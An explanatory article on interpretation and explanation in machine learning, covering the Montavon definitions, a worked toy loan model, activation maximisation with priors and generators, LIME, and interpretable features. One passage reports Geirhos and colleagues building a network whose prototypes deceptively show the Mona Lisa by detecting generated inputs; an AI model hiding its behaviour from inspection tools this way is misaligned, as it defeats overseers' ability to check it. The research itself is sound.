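# Interpretation and explanation in machine learning: from a model's prediction to features a person can understand

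## Models, features and the two definitions

In machine learning, interpretation and explanation are two ways of connecting a model's output with things a person can understand, such as the words of a text, the regions of an image or the entries on an application form. They are needed because most models return only a result, such as "refuse" from a lender's model or "tumour" from a hospital's, with no account of what in the input led to it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for supplying that account.

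Some people want an explanation because a model's prediction affects them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, list loans, graduate admissions and job interviews among the decisions that automated systems now make, and note that many have argued for a right to an explanation in such cases. Developers want to know whether a model does well on a test for the right reasons. An image classifier can do well on pictures of horses because many of them carry the same copyright tag, and a developer can't tell this from the accuracy alone.

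### What a trained model computes

A model is a fixed function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use this definition in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, and argue that machine-learned models differ from classical ones such as Newton's laws only in size. Training sets the numbers inside a machine-learned function, which are called its parameters, or weights. A program runs the function on labelled examples, which are inputs with the right answer attached, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, so every new input goes through the same function.

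The input consists of features. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a feature as an input variable, and gives the example of a model that predicts students' test scores from temperature, humidity and air pressure. The features of a photograph are its pixel values, and those of a text are its words. Researchers also use "feature" for a quantity that a program must compute from the input, such as whether a picture contains stripes. A classifier is a model that predicts a class, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "maple", "oak" or "baobab".

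Take a made-up loan model, small enough to work through by hand. It has three features, each either 0 or 1:

- a is 1 if the applicant has a steady income;
- b is 1 if the applicant has a credit history of over five years;
- c is 1 if the applicant has missed no payments.

The model computes the score 2a + 3bc and approves applicants who score 3 or more. An applicant with all three features, written (1,1,1), scores 2 + 3 = 5 and gets the loan. Because b and c are multiplied, a long credit history and a clean payment record add 3 together but nothing separately. Google calls a feature formed by combining others in this way a feature cross. Feature crosses are found mostly in linear models, which otherwise give each feature its own weight. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible, so a table can list the model's score and decision for each one.

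| Steady income (a) | Long history (b) | No missed payments (c) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refused |

The function produces a score, and the decision depends on how that score compares with a threshold. A person chooses the threshold, as Google points out for two-way classification in general; training does not set it. The difference between score and decision matters for explanation, because a feature can change the score without changing any decision. A steady income always raises the score by 2, but two applicants who differ only in income always get the same decision. If the lender lowered the threshold to 2, income alone would be enough for a loan, even though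 the function would be the same.

Most models that people want explained are far larger than this one. A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A popular one, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with 0 and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. The input layer holds the features and the top layer holds the output scores, typically one per class. The layers between them hold the internal activations, to which nobody has assigned a meaning. In a network that sorts photographs, one score might represent the evidence for "boat" and another the evidence for "dog". A last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods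 Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, far too many for a person to follow from input to output.

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model learns during training to represent a word or other item. The glossary gives the example of a model that has tree species as one of its inputs. There are about 73,000 species, so the simplest way to encode "baobab" is as a list of 73,000 numbers, with a 1 in one position and a 0 in all the others. An embedding layer replaces this with a much shorter list, perhaps 12 numbers. Similar items tend to have similar vectors, which helps the rest of the network, but none of the 12 numbers has to correspond to height, leaf shape or any other trait a botanist would recognise.

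The gradient of an output score gives the rate at which the score changes when each input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan model, if we allow values between 0 and 1, the rates are 2 for a, 3c for b and 3b for c. At (1,1,1) they are 2, 3 and 3. At (1,0,0), an applicant with an income but neither of the other two merits, they are 2, 0 and 0, because a small increase in b has no effect while c is 0, and vice versa. A gradient therefore describes the function near one input and can be quite different near another. Training uses gradients of the prediction error with respect to the weights. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes them, can also compute the gradient of a score with respect to the input features, which takes little computation even for a very large network.

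### Readable models and methods applied afterwards

One way to understand a model is to build it so that people can read it. In interpretability by design, as Molnar describes it, the training algorithm searches only among models of a readable form, such as short decision trees or formulas with few terms. The loan model is readable in this sense. The other way is to train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate, post-hoc method to it. Some post-hoc methods only change the inputs and measure how the outputs respond, so they work on any model, while others use the weights and activations of one type of model. Most techniques researchers use to explain large language models are post hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

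Methods also differ in how much of a model they cover. A local account explains one decision, such as why an applicant got a loan, while a global account describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats coverage as independent of whether a method is post hoc, and every combination exists. Reading the whole of a short decision tree gives a global account, and following its branches for one applicant gives a local account; neither is post hoc. A heatmap that colours the influential pixels of one photograph is post hoc and local. Permutation importance, which measures how much the model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled across a dataset, is post hoc and global. Most methods in computational pathology, which analyses tissue images, are post hoc and local. Work on language also favours local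 accounts, since single predictions are easier to inspect.

The line between readable models and post-hoc methods is not sharp. Logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting probabilities, usually counts as readable, but Molnar notes that an analyst has to convert its coefficients to read them as odds ratios. A linear formula with hundreds of features can be read, but only one coefficient at a time. Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any.

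### The two definitions

The best-known attempt to pin down the two words comes from a tutorial. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, wrote up a session from that year's ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. They remarked that people had attached various meanings to "understanding", "interpreting" and "explaining", and fixed two of the words for the length of the tutorial:

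- An interpretation is "the mapping of an abstract concept (e.g. a predicted class)", and the mapping leads "into a domain that the human can make sense of".
- An explanation is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain", specifically those "that have contributed for a given example to produce a decision", where the decision may be a "classification or regression" (regression being the prediction of a number).

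The abstract concept is usually a neuron in the top layer, such as the one for "boat". Nobody can tell what this neuron responds to by looking at it. Montavon and colleagues count images and texts as interpretable domains because a person can look at an image and read a text. Their examples of domains that are not interpretable are word embeddings and inputs made up of unknown words or symbols.

The second definition depends on the first, because an explanation takes its features from the interpretable domain. An explanation is also narrower, since it concerns one photograph rather than what the network has learned to treat as a boat in general. It might be a heatmap in which the pixels that most strongly support "boat" appear in red or, for a text, a set of highlighted words.

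In the journal version of the tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) kept both definitions word for word and added that each feature can carry a relevance score, a number for how much it contributed. An explanation is then a list of numbers as long as the input, with zeros for the irrelevant features. They also specified that their boat heatmap explains the activation of the boat neuron just before softmax, which is an output score, whereas their definition refers to a decision. The difference may be harmless for a clear picture of a boat, but it matters in the loan model, where steady income contributes 2 points to the score of 5 and makes no difference to the approval. Whether income belongs in the explanation therefore depends on whether the score or the decision is being explained.

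The tutorial limits its aim in two ways that later users of its definitions do not always mention. It takes a trained model as given, so it covers only post-hoc methods. It also uses "understanding" to mean a functional understanding, an account of how the model behaves as a black box, without any attempt "to elucidate its inner workings". Some of its methods use a network's weights and activations, working layer by layer from the output back to the input, but the resulting explanation is about pixels or words and does not describe the role of individual neurons. Research into that kind of question is called mechanistic interpretability, which Günther and colleagues list as a separate branch alongside interpretable models and post-hoc explanation.

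Hohman and colleagues soon quoted both definitions in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of visual tools for inspecting neural networks. But researchers did not agree on the terms. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues listed the two definitions in a table with those from eleven other works in *XAI Handbook* (2021), and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a separate term, attribution, for dividing one prediction among its features. Vilone and Longo raised a more practical difficulty in their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is that the definition of an explanation does not include a way to determine which features belong in the collection.

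Suppose the lender has settled this and tells the applicant that she scored 5 because she has a steady income, a credit history of over five years and no missed payments. She understands every item, and each one contributed to her score, but she can't work out from the list how a change in her circumstances would affect the decision. A missed payment would lower her score to 2, and she would no longer qualify for the loan. Losing her job would lower it to 3, which is still enough. Günther and colleagues propose that a useful explanation must, at a minimum, give the recipient information about the model beyond what the prediction already reveals. Her list arguably meets that requirement because it identifies the features that counted, yet she could easily believe that her job mattered more than her payments. What else does a useful explanation need, besides understandable features?

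## Interpretation as a mapping from a learned concept to inputs

The loan applicant could read her explanation because the lender's model takes in features with plain names. With a photograph classifier, somebody first has to find out what its "boat" neuron responds to. An interpretation in the tutorial's sense maps a learned concept to an interpretable domain, using a program called a model interpreter. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for organising explanation methods, distinguishes running such a program from a person's interpretation, which involves looking at the result and understanding it.

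### What the label "boat" stands for

The tutorial's example of an abstract concept is a predicted class. For the class "boat", the mapping starts from a function that turns pixels into a number, not from the human concept, which covers dinghies, ferries and wrecks on a beach. "Boat" is only the label that people gave to some of the training photographs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) has a definition that fits this better, in which a machine concept is a property whose value for any input depends on some function of the machine. The property can be familiar, such as whether a chatbot refuses to answer, or unfamiliar, such as whether neuron 1383 fires.

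Two classifiers that detect the same kind of object can compute quite different things. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. On the boat photographs of a standard test collection, the network had an average precision of 77.20% and the Fisher vector classifier 70.88%. The scores were fairly close, but heatmaps showed that the network relied mainly on the boat's silhouette, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on water at the bottom of the picture in almost all the photographs. Given a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for "boat" in the wreck's outline, while the Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

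A picture of waves would be an accurate interpretation of "boat" as the Fisher vector classifier learned it, and a developer would want to see it. The same picture would look like a failed interpretation if we started from the human concept of a boat.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to overlap. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked the sentiment of texts reasonably well. They would write its concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from the human concept. They also expect some machine concepts to have no human counterpart, and suggest that one of these lay behind the Go program AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its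 second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The boat classifiers show that a shared label and similar accuracy are no evidence against the general premise, though they don't establish it.

### Building a prototype

The tutorial interprets a class by activation maximisation, which constructs an input, called a prototype, that the model assigns to the class as strongly as possible. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. It starts from a blank or random image, uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the output for the class, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that output, and repeats.

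In its simplest form, the search looks for the image x that maximises

log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

The first term is the log of the probability that the model gives the class. The second is a penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by a constant λ. If zero stands for mid-grey, any departure from grey increases the penalty, so a pixel keeps its colour only if the colour raises the first term enough to offset this. Montavon and colleagues describe the typical result as a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour at strategic places. The model assigns the image to the class with high probability, but the image often looks unnatural.

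In an early version of the method, described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the class score before softmax instead of the class probability. They chose the score because a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the scores of the other classes. A "boat" prototype might then consist largely of things that are unlike dogs or cars. They also tried the probability and got less distinct pictures.

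In the loan model, the prototype of an approved applicant depends on the penalty and the starting point. Let the features take any value from 0 to 1, and maximise 2a + 3bc − λ(a² + b² + c²). With λ = 1, the best input is (1,1,1), the applicant with all three merits. With λ = 2, it is (0.5, 0, 0), which scores 1, so the "prototype" is someone the lender would refuse. Even with λ = 1, a search that starts from (0,0,0) raises a to 1 but never moves b or c, because their gradients are both 0 there. It stops at (1,0,0), an applicant the lender would also refuse. If b and c start slightly above 0, the search reaches (1,1,1).

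For photographs, the larger problem is that there are so many possible images that a loosely constrained search tends to find patterns that excite the neuron but don't look like anything recognisable. *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (2019) points out that such images can be far from anything in the classifier's training or test data, so they don't explain how it behaves on real inputs. Researchers have therefore added priors, which are preferences for images that people can recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes simple priors that favour smoothness or discourage extreme pixel values. *SALVE* (2025) still uses both, along with random transformations of the image at each step, and applies them to features that a second network has extracted from the first one's activations.

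### Adding a model of the data

A more ambitious prior replaces the penalty with a density model p(x), a separate model that estimates how likely an image is to occur in the data. The search then maximises

log p(class | x) + log p(x)

If both models are accurate, this sum equals log p(x | class) plus a constant, by Bayes' rule. The prototype is then the most likely image of the class, rather than just the one the classifier classifies most confidently.

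The density model can determine the prototype and hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of empty water a 99% probability of "boat" and a photograph of a boat on water 95%. The classifier's term alone would select the empty water, revealing that the classifier accepts water without a boat. But the two log probabilities differ by only about 0.04. A density model that rates the boat photograph just 10% more likely adds about 0.1 in its favour and reverses the choice. The developer then sees a boat and concludes that the classifier works. Since log p(class | x) can't rise above 0, it hardly differs between images that the classifier already recognises with confidence, so p(x) determines which of them becomes the prototype.

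Montavon and colleagues note that if the density model fits its data too closely, the search in effect maximises p(x) itself. They warn against this when checking a classifier, because it could hide the classifier's failures, and suggest that a rather weak density model, such as one that merely favours natural colours, can be enough. Someone who trusts the classifier and wants to learn about the class from it should instead avoid a density model that is too weak, because the prototype may then lie far from real data and represent only an oddity of the classifier.

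Good density models of photographs are hard to train. The third version avoids them by using a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image g(z). In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to do this in competition with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The search now runs over codes instead of pixels:

log p(class | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

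When the search ends, the generator converts the best code z* into the prototype g(z*). The search can only find images that the generator can produce. A small penalty ‖z‖² now indicates a typical code rather than a grey image, because the generator's codes come from a bell-shaped distribution around zero.

*GAN-based Generation* uses the probability of a generator's input code as a stand-in for the density of the resulting image, assuming that a well-trained generator makes the two roughly proportional. Montavon and colleagues caution that likely codes do not necessarily produce images in dense regions of the input space. They seem right in general, because a generator can map one group of codes to many different images and another group to nearly identical ones.

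They also compared the three approaches on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network recognised every prototype with full certainty, but the ones made with a simple penalty were blurry. Only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. The classifier's certainty therefore gives no reason to prefer the realistic prototypes.

### How much comes from the generator?

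Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) introduced the search over codes in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. To test whether the features of their images came from the neuron or from the generator, they trained three networks on 2,000 classes each. Half of the classes contained ordinary photographs, and the other half contained photographs altered in one way for each network: cut into quarters and reassembled at random, given swapped colour channels, or blurred. They used the same generator throughout. For the ordinary classes it usually produced coherent, natural-looking objects, and for the altered classes it produced correspondingly jumbled, miscoloured or washed-out objects.

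In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues traced prototypes that showed no complete object, such as patches of fur in place of a dog, to the training data. They took five classes with such prototypes and moved the photographs showing a standard view of the object into new classes. After retraining, the prototypes for the new classes showed the standard view. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps, which had given good prototypes from the start.

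These are good results for the method, but the alterations were large and affected every photograph in a class, so the method could still miss a subtler fault. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, we can't tell whether the grass matters. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesised from scratch contains grass, the neuron is more likely to have learned to use grass. That inference is fair with a hand-made prior but weaker with a generator trained on real photographs, since the generator may have learned that grass goes with lawn mowers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes the contributions of the generator and the network under study as difficult to tell apart.

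### What a maximum leaves out

Even a perfect search finds only where a function is highest. The loan model scores highest at (1,1,1), but this doesn't show that income is required, because an applicant with the other two merits and no steady income also gets the loan. A rival model with the score 5abc gives the same top score of 5 to the same applicant and the same lowest score of 0 to an applicant with none of the merits, but it refuses the applicant who lacks only a steady income. A lender who saw only the best and worst cases could not tell the two models apart.

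In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) considered a person who knows which inputs make a unit most and least active, knows its activation on each, and has to predict its activation on a new input. They proved that if the person otherwise knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, no method can guarantee a better prediction than guessing halfway between the two activations. No method can even guarantee the right answer about which of the two is closer. Among the kinds of function they examined, exact prediction was possible only for constants and for straight lines in a single variable.

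This is a worst-case result, and a prototype may still be informative about a particular network. But Geirhos and colleagues also compared the activations that prototypes and photographs caused inside an ordinary image classifier. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a prototype resembled those for photographs of its class about as little as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. The network evidently processes prototypes and photographs differently, even though it reaches the same output.

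Someone who controls a network can make its prototypes much more misleading. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit that detects whether an input is a photograph or a prototype being generated, and used it to make a network's prototypes show the Mona Lisa. In a similar network, they shuffled the prototypes of all the classes while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They recommend using prototypes to explore a network but advise against relying on them to confirm a hypothesis.

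### From a class to a single input

A single prototype is also a poor summary when a class has several distinct forms. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for photographs of horses and found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised them in four ways: by a horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by a copyright tag in upright pictures, and by a copyright tag in wide pictures. No single image represents all four well. Possible remedies include making several prototypes per class and studying only part of the input space, such as patients at one stage of a disease.

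Montavon and colleagues take the second idea to its limit, which leads from interpretation to explanation. They choose a reference input x₀ and add a term that penalises distance from it, η‖x − x₀‖². A larger η keeps the prototype closer to x₀. For the loan applicant without a steady income, (0,1,1), the prototype maximises 2a + 3bc minus this penalty, which gives (1/η, 1, 1) for any η of at least 1. The prototype's income value is 0.5 when η = 2, 0.1 when η = 10 and 0.01 when η = 100. As η grows, the prototype of a good applicant approaches the applicant the lender started with.

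The prototype is then no longer informative, so the tutorial keeps x₀ and looks for the features that make it an instance of the class, rather than looking for a new input that represents the class. The result is a set of relevance scores for an existing image, which fits the tutorial's definition of an explanation.

When η is large, the small distance that each feature still moves from x₀ is proportional to the gradient at x₀, provided the feature is free to move. This suggests using the gradient to score features. To make a class image, Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and followed the gradient step by step. To find the important pixels of one photograph, they computed the same gradient once, at that photograph, and used its size at each pixel to measure influence. Other ways of scoring features give different results, but all of them start from a particular input.

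Explanations of individual predictions can also reveal what a model has learned about a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered what the Fisher vector classifier had learned about boats by looking at heatmaps for many separate photographs.

### Which way the arrow points

The tutorial's mapping runs from an abstract concept to something concrete. Others define interpretation in the opposite direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, write it as a function

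g: E_m → E_h

E_m is a space that describes the model's state, including its input features and activations, and E_h is a space of concepts that people understand, such as "striped" or "curly". Kim and colleagues allow g to leave some of the model's state unexplained, and they accept that it can't cover every human concept.

Both definitions start from the model, but they differ on whether an interpretation can end at pixels. In the tutorial's definition, it can end at an image, such as a picture of stripes. Kim and colleagues' mapping ends at a concept such as "striped". They put pixels in E_m, with the things that need interpreting, because a pixel value doesn't correspond to any concept that a person would use.

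In *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018) object to the tutorial's definition. They accept that it may suit its purpose but find it counterintuitive, because people generally start from something concrete, such as an image or a text, and arrive at a more abstract meaning. They define interpretation as a function f_b: I_b → M_b from inputs to meanings, where b is the "bearer", the person or model whose interpretation it is. An annotator who marks a tweet as sarcastic is interpreting it, and so is a classifier that labels a photograph "boat". Prototypes are characteristic inputs of this function. Blandfort and colleagues therefore regard what the tutorial calls an interpretation as a way of analysing an interpretation.

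Other uses of the term do not settle the dispute. In formal logic, an interpretation assigns objects to symbols, which is closer to the tutorial's direction, from concept to inputs. *What is Interpretability?* starts with an explanation, whereas in the tutorial an explanation depends on an interpretation. In that paper, one interprets an explanation to make it easier to understand, and the result is another explanation.

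The two directions can be reconciled, because a person who uses a prototype goes through both. The program maps the "boat" neuron to a picture, which is the tutorial's step from abstract to concrete. The person then looks at the picture and thinks "water", which is the step from concrete to abstract that Blandfort and colleagues describe. Together, the two steps lead from the model to a human concept, as g does. Kim and colleagues also combine these steps. They use example pictures to find a direction in the network's activations that stands for a concept, then apply activation maximisation to that direction and check whether the resulting pattern looks like the concept, such as a corgi or knitted fabric.

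A classifier gives many photographs the same label, so going from the label back to one photograph requires a choice and is not simply the inverse of classification. Activation maximisation selects the highest-scoring image that the prior allows, so the prior strongly influences the result.

The choice of direction depends on what someone wants to find out. The scheme of Blandfort and colleagues is convenient for comparing interpreters, such as two annotators who disagree about which tweets are aggressive, because it treats people and models alike and needs only their inputs and answers. A mapping into human concepts can measure a specific suspected influence, such as that of stripes on the prediction "zebra". But it can only cover concepts someone thought to include, so a developer who never suspected water would not test the boat classifier for it. A prototype might show the water anyway,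 though the developer would still have to decide whether a patch of blue ripples is water, sky or nothing recognizable.

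## What makes an input feature interpretable

The tutorial's definitions of interpretation and explanation both depend on a domain that a person can make sense of. Montavon and colleagues list images and texts as examples of such domains, and word embeddings and undocumented input features as counterexamples, but they give no test for telling them apart. A picture does not always provide a domain that a person can make sense of, as a patch of blue ripples shows.

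Undocumented features are easier to fix than embeddings, whose numbers may have no meaning to document. Suppose the lender's database labelled the three columns x7, x12 and x30. The loan model would then compute 2·x7 + 3·x12·x30, which is the same function and just as short. An applicant told that her x12 was 0 would learn nothing, but one line of documentation would solve the problem.

Some researchers don't count pixels as interpretable features. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) say that explanations should use "understandable terms", which come from knowledge of the task's field or from common knowledge. They list pixels and word embeddings as raw input. Their understandable terms for images are patches and visual concepts, such as colours, materials and parts of objects.

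The disagreement is partly about whether the whole input or each of its features has to be interpretable. A person can understand a whole photograph, but a single pixel is only a coloured dot. In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues define an explanation as a collection of single features, which can be regions, pixels or even the colour components of a pixel. At the finest level, an explanation might give a relevance score to the amount of red in one pixel, which means little on its own even though the photograph is clear.

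### LIME's on-off features

An explanation can use different features from the model it explains. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a popular post-hoc method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. The paper distinguishes the original input x, a list of d numbers, from its "interpretable representation".

x′ ∈ {0,1}^d′

The interpretable representation of an input is a list of d′ zeros and ones. Each position stands for a component that a person can recognise, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

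In a text, the components are words. The classifier may turn every word into an embedding, but the explanation refers only to whether a word such as "excellent" is present. In a photograph, the components are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, d is 120,000. If a program cuts it into 50 patches, d′ is 50, and the unaltered photograph is represented by a list of fifty 1s. Changing the seventh 1 to a 0 greys out the seventh patch. LIME converts the altered list back into an ordinary image, because the classifier accepts only images, and records the new prediction.

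This lets LIME explain a model whose own features nobody could read, but the choice of components limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of patches can't explain this model, because every patch is sepia and greying one out leaves the rest sepia. LIME might list a hat and a parked car as each supporting "retro" a little, and a reader might well believe it. None of the 50 switches changes the tone of a patch while keeping its contents, so no combination of them tests tone separately. An extra switch that restored natural colours to the whole photograph would test it, but somebody would first have to suspect that tone mattered.

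Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the representation determines what question an explanation addresses. With patches, the question is how the prediction would change if part of the picture were missing. This is not well defined, because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so something has to fill the missing part. Sokol and Flach covered all but one patch of a photograph that a classifier had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%. When they used black, it fell to 9%. Patches tend to follow the edges of objects, so average colours can leave the dog's outline visible. A reader told that the patches were "absent" would assume that the dog was no longer visible to the classifier.

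Words are easier to remove, since many text classifiers accept a shorter sentence. But a representation with one on/off feature per word ignores word order and treats "not" and "good" as unrelated. Sokol and Flach suggest adding features for groups of words, so that an explanation could refer to "not good" as a unit.

### Ten properties of features

Columns in a table usually have names, unlike pixels in a photograph, but Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that names were not enough to make features interpretable. They had worked on models for child welfare, online education, cybersecurity, health care and satellite monitoring. The child-welfare model produced a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. It was a linear regression, a standard example of a readable model, with over 400 features. People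 had chosen the features and named them in ordinary language, yet most of the staff's confusion and distrust came from the features, not the type of model or explanation. For example, one feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

They conclude from this experience that models are only as interpretable as their features. For example, when the loan model's columns are renamed x7, x12 and x30, the applicant can't use the formula even though it is simple. Clear features don't guarantee an interpretable model, however, because there can be too many to follow, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out.

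Zytek and colleagues also searched the research literature and found 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition or measure, and 47 mentioned such features without elaboration. The researchers propose replacing the single word "interpretable" with ten properties, and say the list is not exhaustive. Some of their examples come from a made-up model that predicts a car's top speed.

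| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The feature correlates with the outcome | Horsepower, for top speed |
| Model-compatible | The model can run on it without an error | "Colour is blue", as true or false |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Horsepower after rescaling |
| Readable | Users know the words or codes | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is the most natural for users | "The child has no siblings", not "the child has siblings: FALSE" |
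| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity that users can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, but not colour, for top speed |
| Abstract concept | Experts have combined other features into a familiar idea | "Participation" in an online course, from videos watched and homework attempted |
| Trackable | Users can trace the value to the raw data | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal |
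| Simulatable | Users could recompute the value themselves | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be an average |

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. In the car example, x12 is predictive and model-ready but unreadable, while colour is readable and understandable but unrelated to speed. One expert who reviewed the child-welfare model saw that missing dates of birth for two parents greatly lowered the predicted risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The feature was clearly worded and evidently affected the model's predictions, but it was not meaningful to the expert. It may still have been the most useful item on the list for someone checking the model for faults, because it suggests that the model had learned something about record-keeping. A developer who allowed only meaningful features would never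 see such an item. Zytek and colleagues add that this restriction could also stop a model from finding real patterns that nobody expected.

### From the model's form to the reader's

Developers often make features obscure because many models accept only numbers and some work better when the numbers have similar ranges. Zytek and colleagues illustrate this with data on Roosevelt National Forest, where one patch has an elevation of 3,179 metres. Standardisation, which expresses a value as its distance from the average in standard deviations, turns this into 0.784. One-hot encoding turns the name of the patch's wilderness area, one of four, into four true-or-false columns. A forester would probably prefer to see "subalpine" and the name of the wilderness area.

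Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, describe software that converts explanations of tabular data into such a form. It distinguishes four forms of the same data, which they illustrate with the location of a block of houses:

- The original data give the latitude and longitude.
- The model needs true-or-false columns, such as "neighbourhood is Oceanview: true".
- The explanation algorithm needs one column that names the neighbourhood.
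- The reader needs "Oceanview (San Francisco)".

The explanation algorithm uses its own form of the data because some methods shuffle the values in a column. If each neighbourhood has its own true-or-false column, shuffling those columns separately could place a block in two neighbourhoods at once, or in none.

Pyreal first converts the original data for the explanation algorithm, which converts them again whenever it needs a prediction from the model. In the resulting explanation, Pyreal then undoes the conversions that made the features harder to read and applies any that make them easier to read. Undoing a conversion on the data can be simple arithmetic, such as turning 0.784 back into 3,179 metres. Relevance scores need separate rules. If the scores are additive, undoing standardisation leaves them unchanged, a feature the developer dropped gets a score of 0, and Pyreal adds the scores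 of one-hot columns to get the original feature's score.

This last rule can give the wrong answer for Shapley values, a common type of relevance score that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) show in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that the sum of the columns' Shapley values generally differs from the original feature's Shapley value, because the number of columns affects how the prediction is divided.

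The rival loan model, with the score 5abc, shows how this happens. If a missing merit counts as 0, an applicant with all three merits scores 5, and losing any one would reduce the score to 0. Each merit therefore gets an equal share of 5/3, and adding the shares for b and c gives about 3.33 for "credit record". If credit record is treated as a single feature from the start, it and income are equally necessary and get 2.5 each. Amoukou and colleagues recommend this second calculation for one-hot columns because it recovers the value for the original feature. In their simulation, the choice of encoding could reverse the sign of a feature's score.

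Other conversions can't be reversed. If a developer has combined several columns into one number, a score for that number doesn't show how much each column contributed. Ranges cause a related problem because many amounts count as "high sugar content", though that phrase may be easier to take in than "70g of sugar per 100g". In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019) argue that every interpretable input should correspond to exactly one original input. LIME's words and patches meet this condition, provided that the way of filling a patch is fixed. Its ranges don't, so LIME has to draw a number at random from the range before it can query the model, and two runs can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

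A more readable feature can also hide what the model uses. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending if a person is black, and a developer who includes race in a feature called "socioeconomic factors". Readers would recognise the phrase but would not learn that the model uses race. They could see what went into the feature if it were also simulatable, which is a good reason to want more than familiar wording.

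### Pixels and the red sports car

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses a photograph of a red sports car to examine whether pixels are interpretable features. A model labels the photograph "positive", and a heatmap highlights the pixels most responsible for the label. But these pixels don't show whether the model responded to the car itself, its red colour or its sporty look.

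Three models could produce the same heatmap even if one classifies cars as positive, another red things, and the third sporty things. Only the first would classify a grey family car as positive, and only the second would classify a red apple as positive. Someone who understood the heatmap as a picture could not predict either result from it.

Larger patches don't solve this, because greying out the car's door removes part of a car, some red paint and a sporty shape all at once. The same difficulty arises with the sepia photographs, where the model uses a property that every patch shares. In both cases the explanation only identifies regions of the image, though the model may depend on a property of what they show.

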